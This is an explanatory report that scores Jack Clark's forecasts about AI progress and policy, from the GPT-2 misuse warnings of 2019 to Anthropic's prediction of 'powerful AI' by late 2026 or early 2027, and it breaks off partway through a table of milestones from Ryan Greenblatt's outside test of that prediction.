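# Jack Clark's forecasts about AI progress and policy, and how they have turned out

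## Who Jack Clark is and how his forecasts are scored

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and has written Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, since 2016. There and elsewhere, he has spent ten years predicting what AI systems will be able to do and how governments will need to respond. He gave dates for some of these predictions and probabilities for a few, so by December 2026 anyone can check a fair number of them against what happened.

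Clark came to AI through journalism, reporting on distributed systems for The Register and then moving to Bloomberg, where he was "the world's only neural network reporter", according to the website of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He sent out the newsletter's first issue on 1 August 2016. Three weeks later, in the fourth issue, he told readers that he had joined the AI lab OpenAI as Strategy and Communications Director, a job he described as explaining AI to the world, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director. In 2017 he was also a founding member of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly collection of statistics on the field, and according to Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* he co-chaired it from 2019 to 2024.

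Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and served as its Head of Policy until March 2026. Anthropic then made him Head of Public Benefit and put him in charge of the Anthropic Institute, a new division that studies how advanced AI affects society. The Institute combines three existing research teams. One tests the limits of what AI models can do, another studies how people use them, and the third tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. The Institute is also working on forecasting AI progress.

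Clark predicts the behavior of an industry he helps to run. In October 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps make it happen. He sees models and research results before the public does, which should help him with short-range forecasts. His company also gains when customers and investors believe that AI will soon be very capable. A correct forecast from him is therefore less surprising than the same forecast from an outsider, though neither fact changes whether it came true.

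### Where he makes forecasts

Clark makes his forecasts mainly in his newsletter, which had reached issue 477 by October 2026. Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026), the notice for a talk by Clark at Oxford, puts its readership at more than 120,000. He also posts on social media as @jackclarkSF, lectures, and gives interviews, such as the one in Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, for the American broadcaster NPR. Clark says his speeches draw heavily on the newsletter, so the same prediction can appear in several places. This report counts a repeated prediction once, from the day he first made it, unless he changed the predicted date or the terms.

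Testimony to Congress needs more sorting, because it mixes forecasts with requests. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) asked the Senate Commerce Committee to fund AI testing and computing power that universities could use. Full funding would have been a success for his advocacy but no evidence about his foresight. Statements of need are not forecasts either. The addendum to his June 2025 testimony to a House committee includes an Anthropic estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. The estimate has a number and a date, but a shortfall would not refute it, because it is a claim about what the country ought to build.

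Anthropic also makes predictions as a company, in policy submissions and announcements. These count as Clark's only if he signed, delivered or repeated them. The company's date for "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do long digital work by themselves, counts because Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, gave it to the House committee in the first person, with the words "I believe". The announcement of the Anthropic Institute includes a prediction of "far more dramatic progress" within two years, but this does not count because the announcement is unsigned, and leading the Institute does not make Clark its author. Clark (2025), *Questions for the Record*, contains written answers that he sent to the same committee in September 2025, under his name but worded as "we" and "Anthropic". Forecasts in a document like that count as his,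 but they are weaker evidence of what he personally expects than statements he made for himself.

### What counts as a forecast, and the five verdicts

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and an observable outcome, and much of Clark's writing about the future lacks at least one of these. In the first issue of Import AI, he wrote that reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, would "eventually" simulate and run systems like the power grid. Three issues later, he suspected that Google would "eventually" add a picture-sharpening feature to its photo service, and he wrote that AI would make healthcare "much, much better". The first two predictions can never be proved wrong, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The healthcare prediction has no date either, and there is no agreed measure of "better". Such remarks are ordinary in a newsletter, and some of these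 may well have come true.

Resolution means deciding whether a forecast came true, once the date has passed or the event has happened. There are five possible verdicts. To illustrate them, suppose someone wrote in March 2024, "By the end of 2025 a company will sell a laundry-folding robot for under $1,000."

| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by the date, as the forecaster described it | A $900 robot goes on sale in October 2025 |
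| Partly right | The direction was right, but a stated condition failed | The only robot on sale by the deadline costs $1,400 |
| Wrong | The date passed without the event | No such robot is on sale at the end of 2025, though one appears two months later |
| Open | The date lies ahead and the event has not happened | The same forecast, with a deadline at the end of 2027 |
| Too vague to score | There is no date, or no outcome that fair readers could agree on | "Household robots are going to get much better" |

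Most of the arguments are about the boundary between "partly right" and "wrong". The rule used here comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that publishes predictions each year and grades them the next. It grades a prediction as partly right if the right event came at the wrong size, the right trend came through the wrong company, or the world approached a threshold without crossing it. A prediction that comes true late gets no partial credit. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019 and did not change the grade even after chips had become central to American export controls by 2022. This is harsh, but otherwise a forecaster could predict every plausible development a few years early and get credit whenever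 it happened. It is sensible to keep the verdict and record how late the event was.

Forecasts that something "could" happen are scored differently from forecasts that it "will". A "will" forecast is wrong if its date passes without the event. A "could" forecast claims only that the event was within reach, which may have been true even if it didn't happen, since a laboratory might have been able to build a system and decided against it. A "could" forecast is therefore scored by how close the event came to happening. If it happened, the forecast was right, but it deserves less credit than a "will" forecast because it claimed less. If it nearly happened, the forecast was partly right, and if nobody got near, it was wrong. If there is no relevant evidence, the forecast is too vague to score. "Could" forecasts also can't be used to calculate how well a forecaster's confidence matches results,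 because the word has no fixed probability and one reader may take it to mean 10% while another takes it to mean 70%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Clark has sometimes given probabilities for his forecasts. In 2026, he gave a 60% chance of automated AI research, in which one of the most capable models of its time could train its own successor with no human involved. Probabilities allow a finer test than marking forecasts right or wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated confidence matches results, so that things given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

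The usual measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Someone who claims no knowledge and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time. Squaring the difference penalizes confident errors heavily. A 95% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event happens and about 0.90 if it does not.

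Forecasts near 50% cannot earn impressive scores, however good the forecaster. If someone makes ten forecasts at 60% and exactly six come true, they are perfectly calibrated. The six score 0.16 each and the other four score 0.36 each, for an average of 0.24, which is only 0.01 better than always answering 50%.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, supplied a real case of this. At the start of 2017 he attached probabilities to a list of predictions about that year in AI, and Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, went back over them. Eleven had resolved, seven true and four false. Of the five to which he had given 60%, three came true, which is exactly the promised rate, and those five average 0.24. Over the whole list he reported a score of 0.22 and summed it up as better than chance, "but barely". (His printed sum includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he would leave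 out. Without it the score is 0.21.)

That score depends heavily on a few judgment calls. Three of the true forecasts concerned how well AI systems would play old Atari video games, and at least two of them came true only because of a late system that used far more computing power than its predecessors. Marc Bellemare, the specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought all three would have been false if computing power had been held equal. Brundage marked them true because his original wording had not mentioned computing power. If he had marked them false, his score would have been 0.30, clearly worse than answering 50% throughout. He was stricter about his forecast that one of the top three programs in a tournament for the strategy game StarCraft would use deep learning. The fourth-placed program did, and he marked himself wrong. The forecast would have been a partial under the State of AI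 Report's rules.

All four of Brundage's misses overestimated progress, but he was cautious about reading a bias into this because several of his forecasts could fail in only one direction. A forecast that AI will reach some level by a date is wrong only if progress is slower than predicted. Most of Clark's predictions about AI's abilities have the same form, so a run of overoptimistic misses would need the same caution.

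### Why a short list proves little

Calibration at 60% requires that three out of five such forecasts come true, but luck can often produce the same result. A single resolved forecast at 60% is almost no evidence about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 60%, there is about a 17% chance that four or fewer come true and about a 17% chance that eight or more do. So about one time in three, this forecaster looks clearly overconfident or clearly underconfident. A forecaster whose "60%" events happen only 40% of the time still has a one-in-six chance of getting six or more out of ten. Even a hundred forecasts would fix the true rate only to within about ten percentage points either way.

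AI forecasts carry less information than this arithmetic suggests because they are not independent. Predictions that models will write most software, run experiments and help to train their successors all depend on the same trend, so they tend to come true or fail together. Ten such forecasts may carry only as much information as three or four independent ones.

The score also depends on which forecasts are counted. A writer might make 100 checkable predictions and get half of them right. If admirers remember 20 of the hits, and only five of the misses were embarrassing enough to be remembered, anyone who scores the predictions still quoted will find a success rate of 80%. A hostile collector could select mostly misses from the same archive and get the reverse. Clark has written hundreds of newsletter issues, and the lines people still quote are the striking ones, so a count of verdicts on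 his best-known forecasts doesn't measure his hit rate over ten years.

The State of AI Report largely avoids this trap by publishing a fixed list of about ten predictions each year and grading it in the following report. It counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial earns half a point. With half credit, the yearly rate has ranged from 44% for the 2018 predictions to 75% for those of 2019. The 2025 list scored 45%, with two hits, five partials and three misses. The report grades its own predictions, though it prints a reason for each verdict. It attaches no probabilities to them, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

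Most of these predictions named something unlikely, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a particular benchmark being beaten within twelve months, so 48% is a better result than it would be for coin flips. A forecaster could beat it easily by predicting every year that nothing unusual would happen. With half credit, the 59 predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but 38% on both geopolitics and investment. Clark forecasts both what AI will be able to do and what governments will do about it, so a similar gap in his record would not be surprising. The comparison is rough, though, because only four predictions were about geopolitics, and the six on domestic policy scored 67%.

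## Forecasts up to 2024: the GPT-2 warnings, early testimony and Clark's own reviews

Clark's best-known early forecast is a warning about a language model, and he has since assessed it himself. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word, and declined to publish the full version because it feared people would misuse it. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), with six colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, and Miles Brundage. Its forecasts therefore count as Clark's, though he shares them with the other signatories.

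GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a given opening coherently for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

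### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine for such models:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked content for social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

Alongside these it named four benign uses: writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation learned without paired examples, and better speech recognition.

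The announcement also contained two forecasts that got less attention. OpenAI expected GPT-2's performance on tasks such as translation and question answering to keep rising with more computing power and data. It also knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but believed that withholding the original would limit how many did so at first.

OpenAI gave no dates for the misuses and wrote only that it could "imagine" them, so read strictly, the list is too vague to score. But withholding the model made sense only if GPT-2 or something like it was already good enough to do harm, which implies a rough deadline. It is therefore fair to score the list against what a model of that class could do in 2019, and to count misuses that arrived later with better models as late.

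OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a 345-million-parameter version in May 2019 and a 774-million one in August. With the August release, it predicted that the issues raised by large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", which is also too vague to score. In November it released the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). That finding is limited because for those nine months the public had only the smaller versions and other people's copies, so nobody had yet tested the effects of releasing the full model widely.

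### Clark's grade and an independent one

Five years later, Clark reviewed the episode in "GPT2, Five Years On", an essay in *Import AI 375*. He concluded that everything on both lists had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. He wrote that the misuses he and his colleagues had thought imminent were further away and, so far, less significant than they had believed, and that "the internet still has integrity".

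He didn't say how long the delay was, but his explanation suggests about three years and nine months from the warning. By his account, he and his colleagues had asked in 2019 what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, but very few organizations, even intelligence agencies, have OpenAI's skills and money. Large-scale misuse required technology simple enough for anyone to use, and his main example of a simple interface is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

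| Misuse | Evidence about GPT-2 in 2019 | Clark's grade in 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Readers found its articles nearly as believable as real ones | Happened, but late | Partly right |
| Impersonation | No experiment | Happened, but late | Too vague to score |
| Abusive or faked posts | It wrote product reviews to order | Happened, but late | Partly right |
| Spam and phishing | No experiment in the announcement | Happened, but late | Too vague to score |

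Of the GPT-2 warnings, the one about fake news has the best evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers at Cornell University, working with OpenAI, found that readers judged GPT-2's output to be genuine news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. So the misuse was possible, though OpenAI had no strong evidence that anyone had attempted it. OpenAI also showed that GPT-2, after extra training on Amazon reviews, could write a review for a chosen product category and star rating. This is close to the faked posts OpenAI warned about, though it involved a shopping site and no malicious user. Clark concedes that he and his colleagues ran no experiment to back up the warning about impersonation, and he thinks this made their reasoning harder to trust.

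Clark's grade is more generous than these verdicts because he counts a misuse as a hit if it has happened at any time with any model. He doesn't cite a case for any of the four misuses. Few people would dispute that language models were writing spam and fake posts by 2024, but a list of misuses with no deadline is very unlikely to be proved wrong, and the scoring rules give no credit for a forecast that comes true late. He is also generous about the benign uses. Writing assistants and chatbots did arrive, and they came from the same line of models as GPT-2. Speech recognition improved too, but he offers no evidence that systems like GPT-2 were the cause, as the forecast said they would be.

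On timing there is no disagreement. If withholding the model implied that serious harm was close, that forecast was wrong.

Clark may be too hard on himself about what the list left out. He thought that by 2024 the most disruptive use of language models was probably producing low-grade content to make money online, and he counts this as something OpenAI failed to foresee. The list did omit the motive, but it included spam, which is similar to this kind of content.

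The announcement's most important forecast, about scale, was right. It gave no date but depended on a condition, which was met when OpenAI built GPT-3 by making the same kind of model larger. Further scaling, together with training on human feedback, led to ChatGPT and Claude. Clark says he and his colleagues could already see those successors when they looked at GPT-2. They understood where the technology was going much better than who would misuse it, or when.

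OpenAI was also right that others could rebuild the model. Clark names three systems of similar ability that followed: CTRL from the software company Salesforce, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER. He now suspects that holding back GPT-2 led to more replications than publishing it would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. There is no way to test whether withholding the model limited the number of copies, so this part is too vague to score.

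### What he concluded about policy

Clark concluded from all this that people who understand a technology well may correctly foresee its uses, but have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. This matters a great deal if they use the imagined future to justify laws in the present. He also warned against reasoning from one's own "contextual bubble", where it is easy to assume that everyone else shares the abilities and interests of one's colleagues.

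He also argued from cost. A public estimate put the price of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, and he estimated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. He doubled both figures to be careful, which leaves the ratio at 200 to 1, a fall of about 65% a year for five years. The programmer Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost even lower, at around $20. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

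This argument against permanently controlling a particular level of ability is hard to answer. It is weaker against OpenAI's claim in 2019, which was only that withholding the model would give researchers more time to discuss the implications. A nine-month delay can be useful even if anyone can build the same thing cheaply five years later. The argument also barely applies to the most advanced models of any given year, because few organizations can afford to train them.

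By June 2024 Clark had become uneasy about several proposals popular among people worried about advanced AI: licenses for developing AI systems, measures that would make it harder to deploy large open-source models, a worldwide halt to development, and new agencies that companies would need approval from. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, saying it appeared to have discouraged reactor construction in the United States. He argued that governments rarely give up power once they have it, so it is better to push for a few measures that would be good in any future than to design policy around one confident prediction.

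He didn't claim that the worriers were mistaken, and wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving with scale as he expected. But he was unsure whether anyone had properly counted the liberty that regulation would take away if the worriers were right, or the opportunities that would be lost if they were wrong. He included himself among the people making confident claims about the models of 2024, and asked whether they were repeating the mistakes of 2019. Two issues later, he said he had aired his confusion partly in reaction to overconfident statements by others in AI policy. A year after the essay, he told a House committee when he expected powerful AI to arrive.

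In his review, Clark stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor how AI spreads and affects society, and measure what AI systems can do. He thought this was a good idea in every future he could imagine, because so many arguments about AI policy stem from different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve. He had spent much of the time since 2019 promoting it, including by arguing for more money for NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency.

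### Testimony from 2018 to 2023

The same recommendation recurs in Clark's appearances before governments. He was a witness at a House hearing on 18 April 2018, according to his biography published by the U.S. House (2018). His 2022 request to the Senate included money for AI testing. In 2023 he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on the threat AI poses to peace. There he called for ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuses and safety flaws, according to Sizzltek's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. These get no verdicts because they are requests rather than forecasts.

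Clark came closer to a forecast in June 2019, four months after the GPT-2 announcement, when he testified to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI). In his written statement, he drew on about eight years as a technology journalist to consider how the media might respond to "a landscape filled with increasingly dubious information". This implies that fakes would make information less reliable, but Clark didn't say by how much or by when, so it is too vague to score. In 2024 he remarked that the internet still had integrity, which suggests that things had gone better than he feared.

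He was more guarded about the misuse of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, after he had left the company, than he had been about GPT-2 in 2019, when he signed a list of four possible misuses. In a comment that Willison reprinted in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how much GPT-4 could do, and that people would find out together over the coming years. He concluded that nobody knew the full extent of its plausible misuses.

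### Predictions scattered through the newsletter

At the start of 2017, Clark congratulated Brundage in the newsletter on correctly forecasting how well AI would play Atari games. A year later, he covered Brundage's review of his own 2017 predictions and said that such exercises helped Clark frame his own thinking. But Clark didn't publish a list of his own predictions in the issues around the turn of 2016–17, 2017–18 or 2018–19. Those issues contain only occasional predictions attached to news items.

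In early 2017, Clark wrote that driverless vehicles would spend their first years in small, controlled places such as corporate campuses, amusement parks and tiny states like Singapore. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, opened its first paid taxi service in December 2018 on public streets in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Clark's forecast was partly right, since the first services did keep to limited areas, though not the kind he expected.

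Clark's prediction with the clearest deadline was about neural architecture search, in which software designs neural networks by trying out many possible structures. At the turn of 2017–18, Clark wrote in *Import AI #74* that the method was in its infancy but likely to become "very significant over the next two years", because new and faster chips would help it greatly. Progress was quick. Within weeks, researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had cut the computation it needed by a factor of 1,000, so that a search took less than a day on a single graphics card. Around the start of 2019, a system called Auto-DeepLab took about three days on one processor to design a network for outlining the objects in an image. The network matched a leading system with 55% fewer calculations.

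Clark had the direction right, but the thousandfold saving came from letting the candidate networks share what they had learned, not from new chips. The software no longer had to train each one from scratch. Although the prediction has a date, it is too vague to score, because "very significant" could mean anything from a popular research topic to the standard way of building AI.

In the same issue he predicted that speech would "soon" be spoofable. Google's Tacotron 2 had just produced speech that he had trouble telling from a human voice, and he thought the next step would be to copy a particular person's voice from a small amount of audio. In June 2024 he reported that Microsoft's VALL-E 2 could do this from a three-second sample. Microsoft had no plans to release it, but he expected someone to use the capability "soon". The technology developed as he predicted, but he gave no deadline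 beyond "soon", a word he used in both forecasts, more than six years apart.

Other predictions have the same problem. In *Import AI 126*, Clark made a "highly-speculative prediction" about XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had talked with more than 660 million people, mostly by combining many hand-built components. He suggested that Microsoft might use its conversations to train a version that learned everything for itself, and that prototypes of this version would be "pretty rubbish" beside the original. That may have been true of early prototypes, but weeks later he was announcing GPT-2, and chatbots descended from it soon surpassed hand-built ones. For once he seems to have expected too little of the technology. In another issue, he discussed a Justin Timberlake video set in 2028 and guessed that real robots would probably "still be pretty crappy" by then. This prediction has a date,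 but judging it would require agreement on what counts as crappy.

In early 2018, after Google had used 450 graphics processors at a time to compare two ways of designing neural networks automatically, Clark wrote that organizations with very large computers would be able to discover dangerous uses of AI early and warn everyone else before the same work could run "on a laptop in a garage". A year later, OpenAI tried to give that kind of warning about GPT-2. The fall in training costs bore out Clark's view that AI abilities would spread from rich laboratories to almost anyone. But the GPT-2 warning came so long before large-scale misuse that many people dismissed it.

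Most issues also end with a short story by Clark, often set in a particular future year. One from early 2017 takes place in 2023, when spambots have learned to win people's trust by arguing with them online. The story resembles the GPT-2 misuse list, but because it is fiction, scoring it as a forecast would be unfair to him whether or not it came true.

### Two claims about the pace of progress

Clark has also made forecasts about AI progress as a whole. In a post in February 2023, he described it as "compounding exponential", a claim too vague to score. A quantity that grows exponentially already compounds, since it follows x(t) = x₀eʳᵗ, where x₀ is its starting value and r is a fixed growth rate. If Clark meant that r itself was rising, the claim could be tested only after someone decided what x was. It could be the computing power used in training, scores on a set of tests or the length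 of the tasks that AI can complete, and these need not speed up together.

In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, Clark predicted that AI would progress faster in 2025 than it had in 2024. This is a much better forecast, because it compares two definite periods and could have turned out false. It still lacks a measure of progress, and the choice of measure can reverse the answer. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20% to 70% in one year and from 70% to 95% in the next. The gain halves from 50 points to 25, so progress has slowed by that measure. But progress has sped up if it is measured by how many times smaller the error rate becomes, because the error rate falls by a factor of 2.7 in the first year (from 80% to 30%) and by a factor of six in the second (from 30% to 5%).

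Time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, avoids this problem because it has no ceiling. By that measure, the forecast would be right if the horizon grew by a larger factor in 2025 than in 2024. But the forecast is too vague to score, because Clark didn't say which measure to use and a scorer could get either result by choosing one afterwards.

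## The claim that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027

In March 2025, three months after predicting that AI progress would speed up in 2025, Clark told Politico that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners would exist in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic had just sent the White House the same description of these systems with a similar date, and Clark presented the forecast to a House committee in June.

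### What Anthropic meant by powerful AI

Anthropic (2025) defined the term in a submission dated 6 March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. A powerful AI system would have four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering
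- use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, which includes handling text, audio and video, controlling a mouse and keyboard, and browsing the internet
- autonomous reasoning through complex tasks over hours, days or even weeks, with questions when needed, "much like a highly capable employee would"
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

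Anthropic summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Parts of the definition are vague. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering, so the comparison with prizewinners cannot be literal in three of the four named fields. "Over weeks" could mean that the AI works by itself for weeks, or that it finishes in an afternoon what would take a person weeks.

The slogan and most of the definition come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in October 2024. In the essay, powerful AI could write extremely good novels, would use a computer more skillfully than the most capable humans, and would run as millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic left these requirements out of its list for the White House, which made that list easier to meet. Clark's forecast should be judged against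 the shorter list, because he gave Politico a version of it.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic and its staff have stated the forecast with very different degrees of confidence. When Anthropic announced the submission on its website, it used a firmer sentence than the submission itself and credited it to Amodei's essay, where Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Clark's answer to Politico, quoted at length in *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark* (Willison, 2025), was firmer still, although he began it with "We have this notion that".

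At the House hearing on 25 June 2025, Clark read out a cautious version of the claim, then gave stronger versions when members questioned him (U.S. House of Representatives, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, rather than Clark, gave the version with the latest deadline to a Senate subcommittee that December. Chhabra's *Statement for the Record* (2025) repeats a sentence from the March submission word for word.

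| Date | Who and where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, website | "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| March 2025 | Clark, Politico | "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| June 2025 | Clark, prepared House testimony | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
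| June 2025 | Clark, answering a House member | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology" | End of 2026 |
| September 2025 | Clark, written answers to the House | "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems" | End of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Chhabra, Senate | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |

In the texts it prepared for government, Anthropic usually said that powerful AI "could" arrive by an early date, and said "will" only when the deadline was as late as January 2029. Clark and the company were more confident in an interview, on the company's website and when answering questions live.

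Clark's answer to Politico matters most for his record because it is his own forecast, he used the word "will", and he listed the abilities the systems would have. His prepared House testimony contains a separate forecast of what "could" happen. His remark about "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026 has the clearest deadline, but it is too vague to score because he didn't say what would count as transformative.

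### How far AI had come by December 2026

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, described the proof as part of a rapid run of AI proofs, some from Google. A month earlier Clark had told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok about AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by Paul Erdős. He said that in many cases the AI had supplied core insights. The Riemann proof had a human co-author, but the definition is about ability, and proving a conjecture that the best mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859 meets any reasonable standard.

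"Most disciplines" is a much harder condition to meet. Theoretical computer science is largely mathematics and benefits from the same ability. Clark rates AI above the vast majority of the world's software engineers, but that is a lower standard than matching the best of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) reported a preprint in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems. That shows great skill at solving problems someone has already posed, but Nobel Prizes in physics usually reward a discovery or a theory that experiments have confirmed.

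The evidence from biology is weaker. Clark's examples in Bangkok were viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, new drug candidates, and largely AI-designed drugs now in trials. People directed this work, and a drug candidate is weak evidence until it succeeds in a trial. Clark spoke only of "first signs" that AI may be able to do science at the frontier. In May he had still been predicting that people and AI would together make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

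The use of digital interfaces is the easiest property to count as met. Anthropic began offering a version of Claude that could operate a mouse and keyboard in October 2024, five months before it wrote the definition in March 2025, and the definition does not specify a level of skill. A strict scorer could still object if one model does the office work and a different one has to generate the video.

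The usual measure of autonomous work is time horizon, which the research group METR estimates by giving AI systems software tasks and comparing the results with how long skilled people need. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. A 40-hour week is ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings. Since Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the horizon would have to double about every five months to reach a full working week by the end of April 2027.

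By late 2026 AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Clark said that one person could now create programs that used to take whole teams. Anthropic also used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This was a huge piece of work, but we can't tell from the line count how often people stepped in. AI has therefore met the "hours" in the definition and, for software, probably the "days". The "weeks" remain unproven, and finishing only half of its assignments would not make AI equivalent to a highly capable employee.

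The evidence on physical equipment comes mainly from Clark, who said in Bangkok that AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely and by themselves. The physical equipment in the definition also includes robots and manufacturing tools. In May, he predicted that two-legged robots would be assisting workers within two years. That timeline doesn't count against the forecast, because the definition is about connecting AI to machines, not how good the machines are.

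Read strictly, Clark's forecast requires a single system with all four properties, including Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. The public evidence as of 6 December 2026 falls short of that, mainly in the experimental sciences. The forecast period hasn't ended, so a final judgment isn't possible yet. If the period ended today, the forecast would be partly right.

A strict reading of the forecast is fairer than a lenient one, because Clark described systems that would each have all of the abilities in the forecast, and "most disciplines" was Anthropic's own condition. The forecast is already right under a lenient reading, in which different systems can supply different abilities, superhuman mathematics makes up for weaker biology, and a day or two of software work counts as long enough.

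The forecast in Clark's prepared House testimony is easier to defend because it claimed only that powerful AI "could be buildable" by early 2027. A near miss would therefore count as partly right, and AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is at least a near miss. Both forecasts concern what a company can build, so an unreleased system would count once there was good evidence of it.

### Whether the date has moved

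Amodei's dates have moved later. In the January 2026 essay he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called it likely if scaling laws, the steady improvement of models with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". That suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, after the window Clark gave Politico. Amodei presented this as a conditional forecast, not a correction, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's March 2025 statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

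In September 2025, Clark gave the House committee a wider window, covering all of 2026 and 2027, in written answers worded on behalf of the company. In October 2026, he told the audience in Bangkok that the singularity "has now begun", meaning a period in which AI speeds up science and technology until people struggle to keep up. This claim is easier to satisfy than the March 2025 forecast of powerful AI, though it sounds bigger, because a period can begin with first signs while the forecast requires a finished system.

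In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If powerful AI has to be able to do AI research by itself, someone confident that it would arrive by early 2027 would probably have named an earlier date. Whether it has to be able to do so is the main point in the most detailed outside test of the powerful AI forecast.

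### Ryan Greenblatt's test

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published that test in November 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He gave Anthropic some credit for making an official prediction with a date, since he knew of no other AI company that had. But he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

He began by turning the definition into abilities that people could check. On his reading, powerful AI could do all of the following with little or no human help:

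- AI research and development, at least as fast as it would go with human labor
- the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, or the first six on a charitable reading. He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July.

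This reading fits Amodei's essay, which describes millions of fast copies, better than it fits the list of four properties that Clark repeated. A single Nobel Prize winner couldn't replace an AI company's whole research staff. Greenblatt considered this objection and thought it hard to reconcile with the phrase "country of geniuses". His response is reasonable, but it makes his test stricter than the four properties.

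He also worked out what progress should look like along the way if Anthropic was right. He did this by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | What should be true by then |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes day-long tasks |
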